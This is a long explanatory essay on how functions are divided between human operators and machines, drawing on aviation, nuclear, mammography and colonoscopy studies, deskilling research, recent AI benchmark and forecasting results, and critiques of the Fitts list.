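*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 173 to 283 per thousand healthy cases. A machine that correctly cleared 77% at any hour would perform worse than the radiologists in the early morning but better in the late morning.

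*A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* sorts the reasons for reallocating a function into four groups: operator, system, task and environment. An operator may be tired or distracted, a machine may fail, a task may become more urgent, or visibility may drop.

Rouse's cockpit team turned to dynamic allocation in the 1970s out of frustration with lists of abilities. The team first tried to get the technology to work and gave little thought to how pilots would interact with it. Inagaki recounts that Rouse later called it a small step from dynamic allocation to varying the kind of help the computer gives. In 1977 Rouse proposed moving functions back and forth to keep the operator's workload near an optimal level. The US military developed the idea further in a program called Pilot's Associate, which exposed many gaps in the technology. Rouse concluded that designers of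 such an aid must thoroughly understand everything else that happens in the cockpit.

### A test for when switching pays

Designers can compare what a switch gains with what it costs. Starting from the best static allocation, switching pays if:

- Share of time the other performer is better × performance gap during that time > switches per hour × cost per switch

The controller in the earlier invented example detects 95% of developing conflicts in light traffic and 80% in heavy traffic, while the machine detects 90% in both. Suppose the airport is open for ten hours a day, traffic is heavy for one hour in total, and eight conflicts an hour develop in light traffic and 24 in heavy traffic. A quarter of all conflicts then occur in heavy traffic, so the controller is the better static choice.

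In heavy traffic, the controller misses 4.8 conflicts an hour and the machine would miss 2.4. Traffic is heavy a tenth of the time, so switching to the machine for those periods would prevent 0.24 missed conflicts per hour of operation. We assume that each handover leads to half a missed conflict on average, because whoever takes over needs time to catch up.

| How the heavy traffic arrives | Switches per hour | Conflicts saved per hour | Conflicts lost to handovers per hour | Does switching pay? |
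|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spell of 60 minutes | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Two spells of 30 minutes | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Barely |
| Three spells of 20 minutes | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | No |
| Six spells of 10 minutes | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | No |

The total time during which the machine is better is the same in every row, so designers also need to know how often conditions change. If they could halve the loss from each handover, perhaps by giving the controller a warning and a summary of the traffic, switching would also be worthwhile with three spells.

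The table assumes that the function switches between human and machine exactly when the traffic changes. If the system recognized only half of each heavy spell, the saving would fall to 0.12, and switching would be worthwhile only if the heavy traffic came in a single long spell.

Inagaki describes an allocation that is dynamic but not adaptive, because control switches regardless of conditions. A hypothetical engineer wants to build a cruise control that trades control of the car's speed with the driver every 20 minutes. The engineer expects drivers to rest during the machine's turns and stay alert during their own. But the 20 minutes may run out just as the car ahead starts to brake. At the airport, if a timer gave each performer half of every kind of traffic, the average detection rate would be about 90.6%. The controller alone would detect 91.25%, without any handovers.

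### What can trigger a switch, and who decides

Inagaki divides the possible triggers into three types.

| Trigger | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An event that designers chose in advance starts the automation | It may not reflect how busy a particular operator is |
| Measurement | Sensors or performance records show that workload or errors have passed a limit | Operators may dislike constant monitoring, sensors may react to small fluctuations, and performance may already have dropped |
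| Model | A model of the operator predicts when performance will drop | An accurate model is hard to build, and one based on the average operator may not fit individuals |

Designers must also decide whether the computer may act on the trigger without an operator's approval. The Aegis naval combat system has several modes. In one, the operator controls everything. In another, the computer prepares the weapon but the operator has to press the fire button. In a third, the computer defends the ship without waiting for the operator, who might not react in time.

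One argument for leaving the decision to people is that computers fail, so operators may have to constantly watch a computer that can reallocate functions by itself, which adds to their work. The main argument for letting the computer decide, which Rouse made in 1988, is that people need help most when they are overloaded, and someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

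*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects studies for the US Navy. In one, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people decide when to use automation during a demanding set of tasks. At first, people who made the largest fuel-management errors used it more often. Later, when people were tired, those with the largest errors seldom used it.

In another of the Navy studies, Hilburn and colleagues compared operator and computer control over when to automate a tracking task. In two of four 20-minute sessions, participants decided when automation would take over the task for two minutes. In the other two, the computer copied another participant's switching times, so the number and timing of switches were the same. Preliminary results showed that performance fell slightly either way, but less when the operator decided. Participants switched between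 3 and 10 times a session, and performance was worse with more switches, though some participants may have switched more because they were already struggling.

Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, used probability to show that neither the person nor the computer should always have the final authority. He later applied the argument to an engine failure during takeoff. Pilots must abandon the takeoff below a decision speed called V1 and continue at or above it. They have one or two seconds to recognize the alert, judge the situation, decide and begin to stop. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

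A simplified version with made-up losses shows how the better choice between pilot and computer can change with speed. Suppose one alert in ten is false and each needless stop causes a loss of 10 units. A computer that obeys every alert has an average loss of 1 unit per alert. The pilot recognizes every false alert but hesitates over one alert in twenty. At low speed, plenty of runway remains, so each hesitation causes a loss of only 2 units and the pilot's average loss is 0.1. Close to V1, each hesitation causes a loss of 100 units and the pilot's average loss is 5. The pilot should therefore decide at low speed and the computer close to V1.

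Inagaki's full model gives the same pattern, with a range of speeds in between where the choice depends on the situation. He also proved that pilots could keep authority throughout only if designers changed the display. An "engine failure" message means stop before V1 and continue after it, so pilots have to interpret it. He suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could move between person and computer.

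The best arrangement can also depend on what designers measure. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The work took the least time when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it within a time limit. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed the operator.

### Experiments that compare static and adaptive allocation

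People become poor at noticing what a steady automatic monitor misses. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual monitoring would help. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did the same kinds of manual task as in the 1993 complacency experiment while a program monitored the engine instruments. In one adaptive group, all participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the program. In the other, participants did so only if they had been missing too many of the program's failures. In the control groups, the program monitored the instruments throughout.

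All groups detected few of the program's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more than the control groups. Morrison's collection describes an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. They detected about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes, and the adaptive groups averaged about 62% afterwards. Experienced pilots benefited too, although they were better at the task from the start. The improvement faded with time, but detection stayed above its original level in a further experiment with a second manual period half an hour after the first.

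The simple test would not have detected this benefit, because it covers performance only while the other performer has the function, and here people improved after they had handed the function back. The result also qualifies Inagaki's objection to timers, since everyone in one of the adaptive groups switched at the same minute. Switching on a timetable can work if nothing dangerous is happening at the time, as was the case in this simulation. But the only static allocation in the control groups was permanent automation, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done even better by watching the instruments themselves throughout.

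*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) compared fixed allocation with three dynamic versions on a simulated robotic arm. In the adaptive version the system chose the level of automation, in the adaptable version the operator chose it, and in the hybrid version the system chose but the operator could override it. The hybrid improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive versions. These results are weaker evidence for switching than they first appear, because the researchers attributed the benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation. A fixed high level might have done as well in routine work, and operators who rely on high automation may be less prepared when the work stops being routine.

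Recent studies have not settled the matter. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people used a remotely controlled robot to perform two-handed tasks. In the first task, those with static assistance reported more negative feelings than those whose assistance adapted to their emotional state, but a third group reported fewer than either. Reported workload rose at first while people got used to a machine that intervened. These self-ratings do not measure how well people did the work.

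*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) reports no significant difference in flight performance or engagement between an adaptive and a fixed condition. Judging by the statistics, only about 14 pilots took part, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. The study was also about training, not how functions are divided between pilot and machine.

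How a system reallocates functions during operation can matter more than whether it does so. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, a doctoral thesis by Lagu, tested four combinations, in which either the person's performance or their heart rate triggered the reallocation of either a whole function or part of it. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall. But partial reallocation triggered by heart rate led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Heart rate worked about as well as performance when the whole function moved, so the heart-rate trigger alone did not explain the extra errors. Designers therefore need to test the trigger and the type of reallocation together.

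Very frequent switching is harmful in itself. Inagaki cites a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Cycles that were too short disrupted performance. A system can switch too often if its trigger reacts to every small change in workload. Designers can reduce this risk by using two limits, for example handing a function to the machine when workload passes 1.0 and returning it to the human only when workload falls below 0.7.

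In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) considers repeatedly switching a function between person and machine a problematic long-term strategy because of the drawbacks of handovers, though he thinks it might work if handovers were completely smooth. He prefers to divide the function between them. In his experiment, 12 pilots flew a simulator while watching instruments and attacking targets on the ground. In some trials they did everything by hand. In others the computer either handled the whole attack or found and identified the target but left the pilot to fire.

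Pilots followed their flight path less accurately when they did everything by hand. They responded faster to the instruments when they kept the decision to fire than when the computer handled the whole attack, probably because they still had to watch the automated attack, so full automation replaced a small action with a monitoring task. Hancock did not compare divided functions with switching, so the experiment supports dividing a function but does not show that switching is worse.

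### Allocating one case at a time

Switching by the hour is unnecessary if the work arrives as separate cases, such as scans or insurance claims. In a method called learning to defer, an AI system learns both to answer and to recognize which cases it should pass to a person. The ideal rule is:

- Person, if the probability that the person is right about this case is at least as high as the probability that the machine's best answer is right
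- Machine, otherwise

This is comparison allocation applied to each case instead of each function. The system learns from past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer.

Most versions assume that the expert is equally reliable all day, so they share the weakness of a static comparison. Mou and colleagues let the expert's accuracy vary over time. Suppose the machine is 85% sure about a scan, and a radiologist gets 90% of similar scans right in the early morning but 80% by noon. The scan should go to the radiologist in the early morning and stay with the machine at noon.

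The system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent results. In tests on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was consistently more accurate than the standard method. The experts were simulated, although those for the picture task followed the changing accuracy of real people. The system also learns about experts only from the cases it has passed to them, and only after someone has checked their answers. In cancer screening, that check can take years, which is too late for the system to detect that a radiologist is tired that morning.

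*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) avoids the wait by basing the decision on how much work the person has already done. It also sets a minimum and a maximum for the person's share of the cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts with a queue, where passing a case to an expert is less worthwhile when many others are waiting. Both methods consider the operator's total workload, which classical comparison allocation leaves out.

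A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a simpler form of case-by-case allocation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan.

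*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI also marked suspicious areas.

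The reading and detection figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
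| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers (found after a clear screening), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

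The saving in readings came from the allocation. If a tenth of scans get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 per woman, close to the actual figure of about 1.15. The extra cancers are harder to attribute, because the marks and risk scores may have helped radiologists notice them regardless of how many readers there were. Some of the extra cancers were early-stage and confined to where they began, and Lång and colleagues list overdiagnosis as a possible side effect that still needed study.

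A fixed allocation can also work in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every scan. Detection was no worse than with two radiologists (1.04 times their rate). The Swedish trial with risk scores found cancers at 1.29 times the standard rate, but the reviewers advise against combining the trials because they were designed to answer different questions. Neither trial shows that case-by-case allocation finds more cancers than a fixed one.

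### The case for keeping the allocation fixed

A static allocation is predictable, because operators always know which functions are theirs. Under an adaptive allocation, they have to know what the system has detected and how it will respond. In Inagaki's example, a car cuts in front of a driver who is using adaptive cruise control. The driver may assume that the system is now following the new car when it is still following the car ahead of that one, and so may not brake in time.

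Confusion over control contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot accidentally instructed the autopilot to abandon the landing but kept trying to land. When the pilot tried to descend, the autopilot pulled up harder, and the pilot then pushed down harder. The accident shows what can happen when a transfer of control goes wrong, although the allocation in this case was not adaptive.

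Training is also simpler with a static allocation. Operators who sometimes perform a function and sometimes supervise it must learn both jobs and the handover between them. Pilots can practice this in simulators, but Inagaki points out that drivers are not always well trained and may not fully understand the automation in their cars. But the extra training also gives operators practice they would otherwise lack.

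Certification becomes harder because there is more to test. The water-treatment plant has 16 possible allocations and 240 possible changes between them, while a static design requires testing only one allocation. Designers can reduce the burden by permitting only two allocations, one for normal work and one for emergencies, with a single change in each direction. The Swedish screening procedure was similarly easy to check because the score that required a second radiologist was set in advance.

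These difficulties may help explain why *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* stated in 2024 that complex safety-critical systems did not yet really use dynamic allocation. That is true only in a narrow sense, since airline pilots and autopilots hand navigation back and forth on ordinary flights. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, note that a car's level of automation also changes during a drive, whatever its official classification, because driving features may switch off in some situations. A fixed allocation avoids handovers only if the machine can perform its functions in every condition it meets. If it cannot, someone will have to take over anyway, perhaps without the warning or practice that a planned handover would provide.

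## How do the rules fare as machines improve and people lose practice?

An operator who has lost skill after two years without performing a function does not regain it by resting, unlike a tired radiologist, who recovers overnight. The machine may have improved over the same two years. Both changes favor the machine, and the allocation itself can cause the operator's decline.

Comparison allocation relies on abilities, leftover allocation on what machines can do and economic allocation on prices, all as they stand at one time. In the invented water-treatment plant, the operator spots odd intake water 90% of the time and the machine 80%. If a newer machine passed 90%, comparison allocation would give it the function. Leftover allocation would automate fault diagnosis as soon as any machine could do it well enough. Economic allocation would automate the dosing if the doser's yearly cost fell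 from $40,000 to below $30,000. If all this happened within five years, all three original allocations would be out of date, even though each shift had looked the same as the one before.

### The human half of the Fitts list since 1951

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering master's students whether humans or machines were better at each of the 11 abilities on the Fitts list. They put the same questions to another 2,948 people from 103 countries through a crowdsourcing service. The survey reported that opinion had reversed on three of the six abilities that the 1951 report credited to people, but on none of the other eight abilities. These answers reflect opinion in 2015. Respondents did not test any machines, and they may have had very different ones in mind.

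| Ability credited to people in 1951 | Opinion in 2015 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Machines better | Machines better |
| Perceiving patterns | Machines better | Machines better at many well-defined tasks |
| Improvising | People better | Best machines excel at unfamiliar computer games |
| Long-term storage and recall | Machines better | Machines better |
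| Inductive reasoning | People better | Best machines solve nearly all of a standard puzzle test |
| Judgment | People better | About level in short-term forecasting, mixed in research |

The least disputed change is in detection. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan calls Fitts's list well out of date because modern sensors and computers exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to people.

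On pattern perception, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which software checked eye images from 900 people with diabetes for damage caused by the disease, without a specialist rereading them. It recognized 87.2% of the people with such damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. But a machine's skill with patterns may not carry over to new data. When outside researchers checked a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

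Diagnosing a patient from a written case depends heavily on recalling the relevant facts. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, the AI model GPT-4 scored 92% on such cases alone, while physicians scored 74% without it and 76% with it. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models are much stronger.

Machines' most recent gains have been in improvising and inductive reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. Other models are far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released the same month, scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a designer who can afford only a small model may still have to leave improvisation to people. Both tests take place on a screen, so a high score does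 not mean that a robot could improvise a repair in a flooded pump room.

### Judgment in forecasting and research

Judgment is harder to test, because people often disagree about which answer is right. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer 2026 ranking. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

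The forecasting firm Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what the results can show about judgment over several years. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but concedes that this matters less than he used to believe. People often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. If he is right, a designer can't conclude that a function belongs to people just because people need judgment to perform it, since a machine may perform it another way.

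*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also tested judgment, giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

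The experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The problems also came with a clear scoring rule, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Neither the 540 AI solutions they classified nor the human ones contained a genuinely new component.

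People also did better than models at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Because the test treats the researchers' choices as correct, it cannot show that a model has better judgment than they do.

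How quickly a comparison goes out of date depends on what designers measure. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. A company that is short of computing time would need to review its allocation much more often than one that cares only about the final result.

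### How automation weakens the fallback

Machines catch up with people faster because people lose some of their skill at tasks that machines take over. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in medicine, gives the usual explanation, which is that people then have fewer chances to repeat the task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they learned. The 1951 report warned of this, but a one-time comparison doesn't account for the loss.

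Loss of practice matters most if people are expected to take over when the machine fails. Suppose a machine cannot handle 1% of cases and passes them to an operator, who gets 90% of them right. The operator then gets one in every thousand of all cases wrong. If lack of practice reduces the operator's success rate to 70%, that rises to three in a thousand, although the machine is as reliable as before.

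In an early aviation study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still mostly scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

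The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

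| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The fall in detection rates may not have been a loss of skill, however. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose the ability to find growths. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. The doctors were also busier. Poland had suspended its national screening program, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies of the kind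 studied. The study has no data on how long each inspection took, so it cannot rule out that the doctors were hurrying. Centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

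Later evidence from a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the journal letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points the other way. Over three years with access to AI, doctors got better at detecting adenomas without it, especially the doctors who were already good at it. According to the letter, however, doctors in the study found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, perhaps because the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. The share of patients with any adenoma may therefore be a poor measure of skill, and in the Polish study the average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

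In an October 2026 review, Sánchez cites only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors lose unaided skill after using AI. He concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence is too weak for designers to factor a rate of skill loss into how they allocate functions, but it is a good reason to measure unaided performance before and after automating.

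None of these studies covers people who start their careers after the machine arrives. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, from "never-skilling", in which a beginner never acquires the ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Never-skilling may be the larger problem for a fallback plan, because beginners have no earlier skill to refresh, as veterans do.

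### Can people stay in practice?

One remedy is to return the function to people on a schedule. The Polish centers did this for a trial, with discouraging results. After the AI arrived, doctors performed 47% of the colonoscopies without it, far more than most companies would accept after paying for automation. Even so, their unaided detection was lower than before. If they had lost focus rather than skill, more unaided days might not have helped. In the earlier flight simulations, ten minutes of manual monitoring did help people notice the program's failures, but those simulations tested attention over an hour or two, and the participants had no long-established skill to lose.

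Periodic manual work also leads to more errors on the cases used for practice if the machine performs better than the operator. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases a week, gets 98% of them right and passes another ten to an operator. An operator who has kept in practice gets 95% right, and one who hasn't gets 75%. To stay in practice, the operator has to take over 50 of the machine's cases a week.

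| Cases the machine passes on each week | Errors that practice prevents | Errors that practice adds | Does practice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Only if errors on that case are much worse |

As machines become more reliable, practicing on real cases becomes harder to justify. Designers can reduce the drawbacks of such practice by having the operator decide first and the machine check the answer, which also corrects the operator immediately. Budzyń and colleagues suggest research on related techniques that make doctors think before accepting advice, but their study did not test any.

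Simulator training puts no real case at risk and can include failures that occur once in a decade. It suits aviation, where airlines already have simulators and a schedule of checks. The 747 results suggest that the sessions should make pilots navigate and diagnose faults without help, since hand flying would mostly exercise the skills they had kept. Many other workplaces have no realistic simulator, and training cannot give beginners the thousands of ordinary cases from which experts learn what normal looks like.

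### Does it help to reapply the rule often?

Designers could repeat a static allocation every year, which would deal with falling prices and most improvements in machines. A year may be too long for some functions, though. On ARC Prize's games without instructions, the best listed score rose from 30.16% on July 24, 2026 to 99.95% on September 2. No organization could retrain its operators and retest its safety procedures that quickly, so organizations would have to decide in advance how large an improvement justifies a change.

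Repeating the comparison works less well for the human side, because each new comparison measures people whom the last allocation has changed. Taken at face value, the Polish figures mean that a designer who compared the two methods after the AI arrived would find that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, and would keep it. But the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had any AI. Both differences could be due to chance, and the centers' patients and workload had changed. Still, Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomized trials, if the doctors in the unaided group were also used to working with it.

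Reapplying leftover allocation offers even less protection, because it ignores human performance. A function returns to people only if the machine no longer meets the standard, and by then they may be unable to perform it. Under economic allocation, the cost of retraining people counts against returning a function to them.

Designers could correct the comparison by using the performance people would reach after retraining. They would then return a function to people if:

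- (Machine's error rate − retrained person's error rate) × number of cases × loss per error > cost of retraining + any extra running cost

The number of cases covers the whole period until the next review. For this test, designers need to know how well a retrained person would perform, so they have to keep records from before automation or keep some operators in practice. Otherwise they can compare the machine with the people they have, but they will not know how much better those people could be with retraining.

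## Can a person be treated as one more performer with a cost and a speed?

All the corrections so far, from adding up workload to testing people after retraining, still describe the operator in numbers such as an error rate, a wage and a share of attention. Jordan objected that this kind of description leads designers to remove people altogether. He argued that people and machines complement each other and cannot usefully be ranked. His argument about removal has a gap, but cost and speed do leave out who is responsible for the outcome and whether the job is worth doing. Experiments so far give complementarity little support, since people working with AI have, on average, done worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

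### How comparison could end by removing people

Jordan started from a complaint by two experienced specialists, Swain and Wohl, that ten years of work since the Fitts list had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. He asked why, and his answer can be set out in four steps:

- To compare a person with a machine, designers need a description that fits both, so they describe the person in machine terms such as speed, force and accuracy.
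- A function described exactly in those terms is a specification, and engineers can build a machine to meet it.
- The machine will then perform the function at least as well as the person.
- Comparison therefore gives one function after another to machines, until designers have, in Jordan's phrase, designed "the man out of the system".

In the invented water-treatment plant, the operator is better than the machine at spotting odd intake water. Suppose the designers ask how, and learn that the water turns cloudy after heavy rain and slightly green when a farm upstream spreads fertilizer. Once they write these signs down as sensor readings and limits, a machine can check for them too, and the operator's advantage shrinks.

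Fitts had reasoned in much the same way in 1962, when he wrote that psychologists do not yet understand the functions that people still perform better. He was commenting on the state of psychology, while Jordan wanted designers to stop comparing people with machines. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason turned the idea into a paradox, in which a machine should perform any task that designers can describe exactly, and only the loosely defined flexibility of a person will do for the rest. In Reason's version the list is useless, because the allocation depends only on whether an exact description exists.

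The weak point in Jordan's argument is the step from comparing a person with a machine to building a machine that can replace the person. Designers can compare how many scans a radiologist and a machine read correctly without knowing how the radiologist does it, so they may still not know how to build a machine that reads as well. Machine learning has narrowed this gap, since engineers can train a system on past cases and their correct answers, much the same record they would use to score the radiologist. Even so, such a machine may cost more than a person, and economic allocation would then keep the person. Jordan identified a tendency of comparison allocation, but he did not show that every comparison must end with the person being replaced.

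He considered the facts in the Fitts list correct. He summed them up by saying that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. He concluded that designers should combine human flexibility with machine consistency instead of treating people and machines as competitors for the same function.

### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected lists like the one from 1951 for a different reason. Such lists rest on the substitution myth, a term Sarter and colleagues used in 1997 for the belief that a machine can take over one function from a person without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together.

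In the notation used earlier, a designer who believes the myth assumes that changing A(f) for one function has no effect on P_H for any other function. Inagaki gives a small counterexample in which someone needs five copies of a ten-page document. The office photocopier can sort and staple the sets, only sort them, or leave both jobs to the person. Each choice takes a different amount of time to enter on the touch panel and leaves a different amount of handwork. Automatic stapling saves the person from stapling but adds a decision and some instructions, which can be more work than stapling by hand. IJtsma found in 2019 that using robots outside a spacecraft could take more of the astronauts' time than doing the job themselves, because the astronauts had to check the robots' work.

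British coal mining provides a larger case, which Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) retell in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* from studies by the Tavistock Institute in London. Before mechanization, small groups of miners with many skills organized their own work, and their pay depended on all the coal that three shifts hauled from their part of the seam. The new equipment brought larger, specialized shift groups, each paid for its own task and coordinated by a deputy. When a problem in one task affected the next, the miners had neither the skills nor the incentive to resolve it together, and productivity fell. Comparing how fast people and machines dig coal would not have revealed this problem. The machines were only part of the cause, because the mines had also adopted an inefficient organization to suit them.

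Dekker and Woods claim more than this evidence supports when they say that deciding "who does what" by numbers does not work. Johnson counted the monitoring that each allocation created in simulated flights, so designers can measure at least some of the new work before they build anything. It is much harder to predict which routines people will invent, or which informal arrangements, like the miners', they will lose.

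### Responsibility without control

One party may carry out a function while another is responsible for the result, a division that cost and speed do not capture. Machines cannot be disciplined or sued, so responsibility usually stays with the operator even when a machine has taken over the work.

Woods described the resulting "responsibility/authority double-bind" in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He imagined a computer consultant that decides which data it needs, has the user collect them, and then offers a solution that the user can only accept or reject. Woods thought users would likely either reject every solution and find reasons to call the machine unreliable, or stop deciding and accept every solution because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He contrasted this with calling in a human specialist, who normally takes over both the decision and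 the responsibility for it.

How the employer assigns blame can produce either outcome. Suppose an operator suffers a penalty of 1 for following a machine that turns out to be wrong, and 9 for overriding one that turns out to be right. The operator is then better off following the machine unless it is more than 90% likely to be wrong. If both mistakes do the plant equal harm, overriding is better for the plant whenever the machine is more than 50% likely to be wrong. With the penalties reversed, the operator would override a machine that was only 11% likely to be wrong. The error rate that a designer would enter as P_H therefore differs between the two cases, even though the operator's skill is the same.

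Woods also quotes a 1984 account of integrated circuit design in which a program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job does not know why the program put the parts where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. In a list of functions, connecting the last five wires would look like a few minutes' work.

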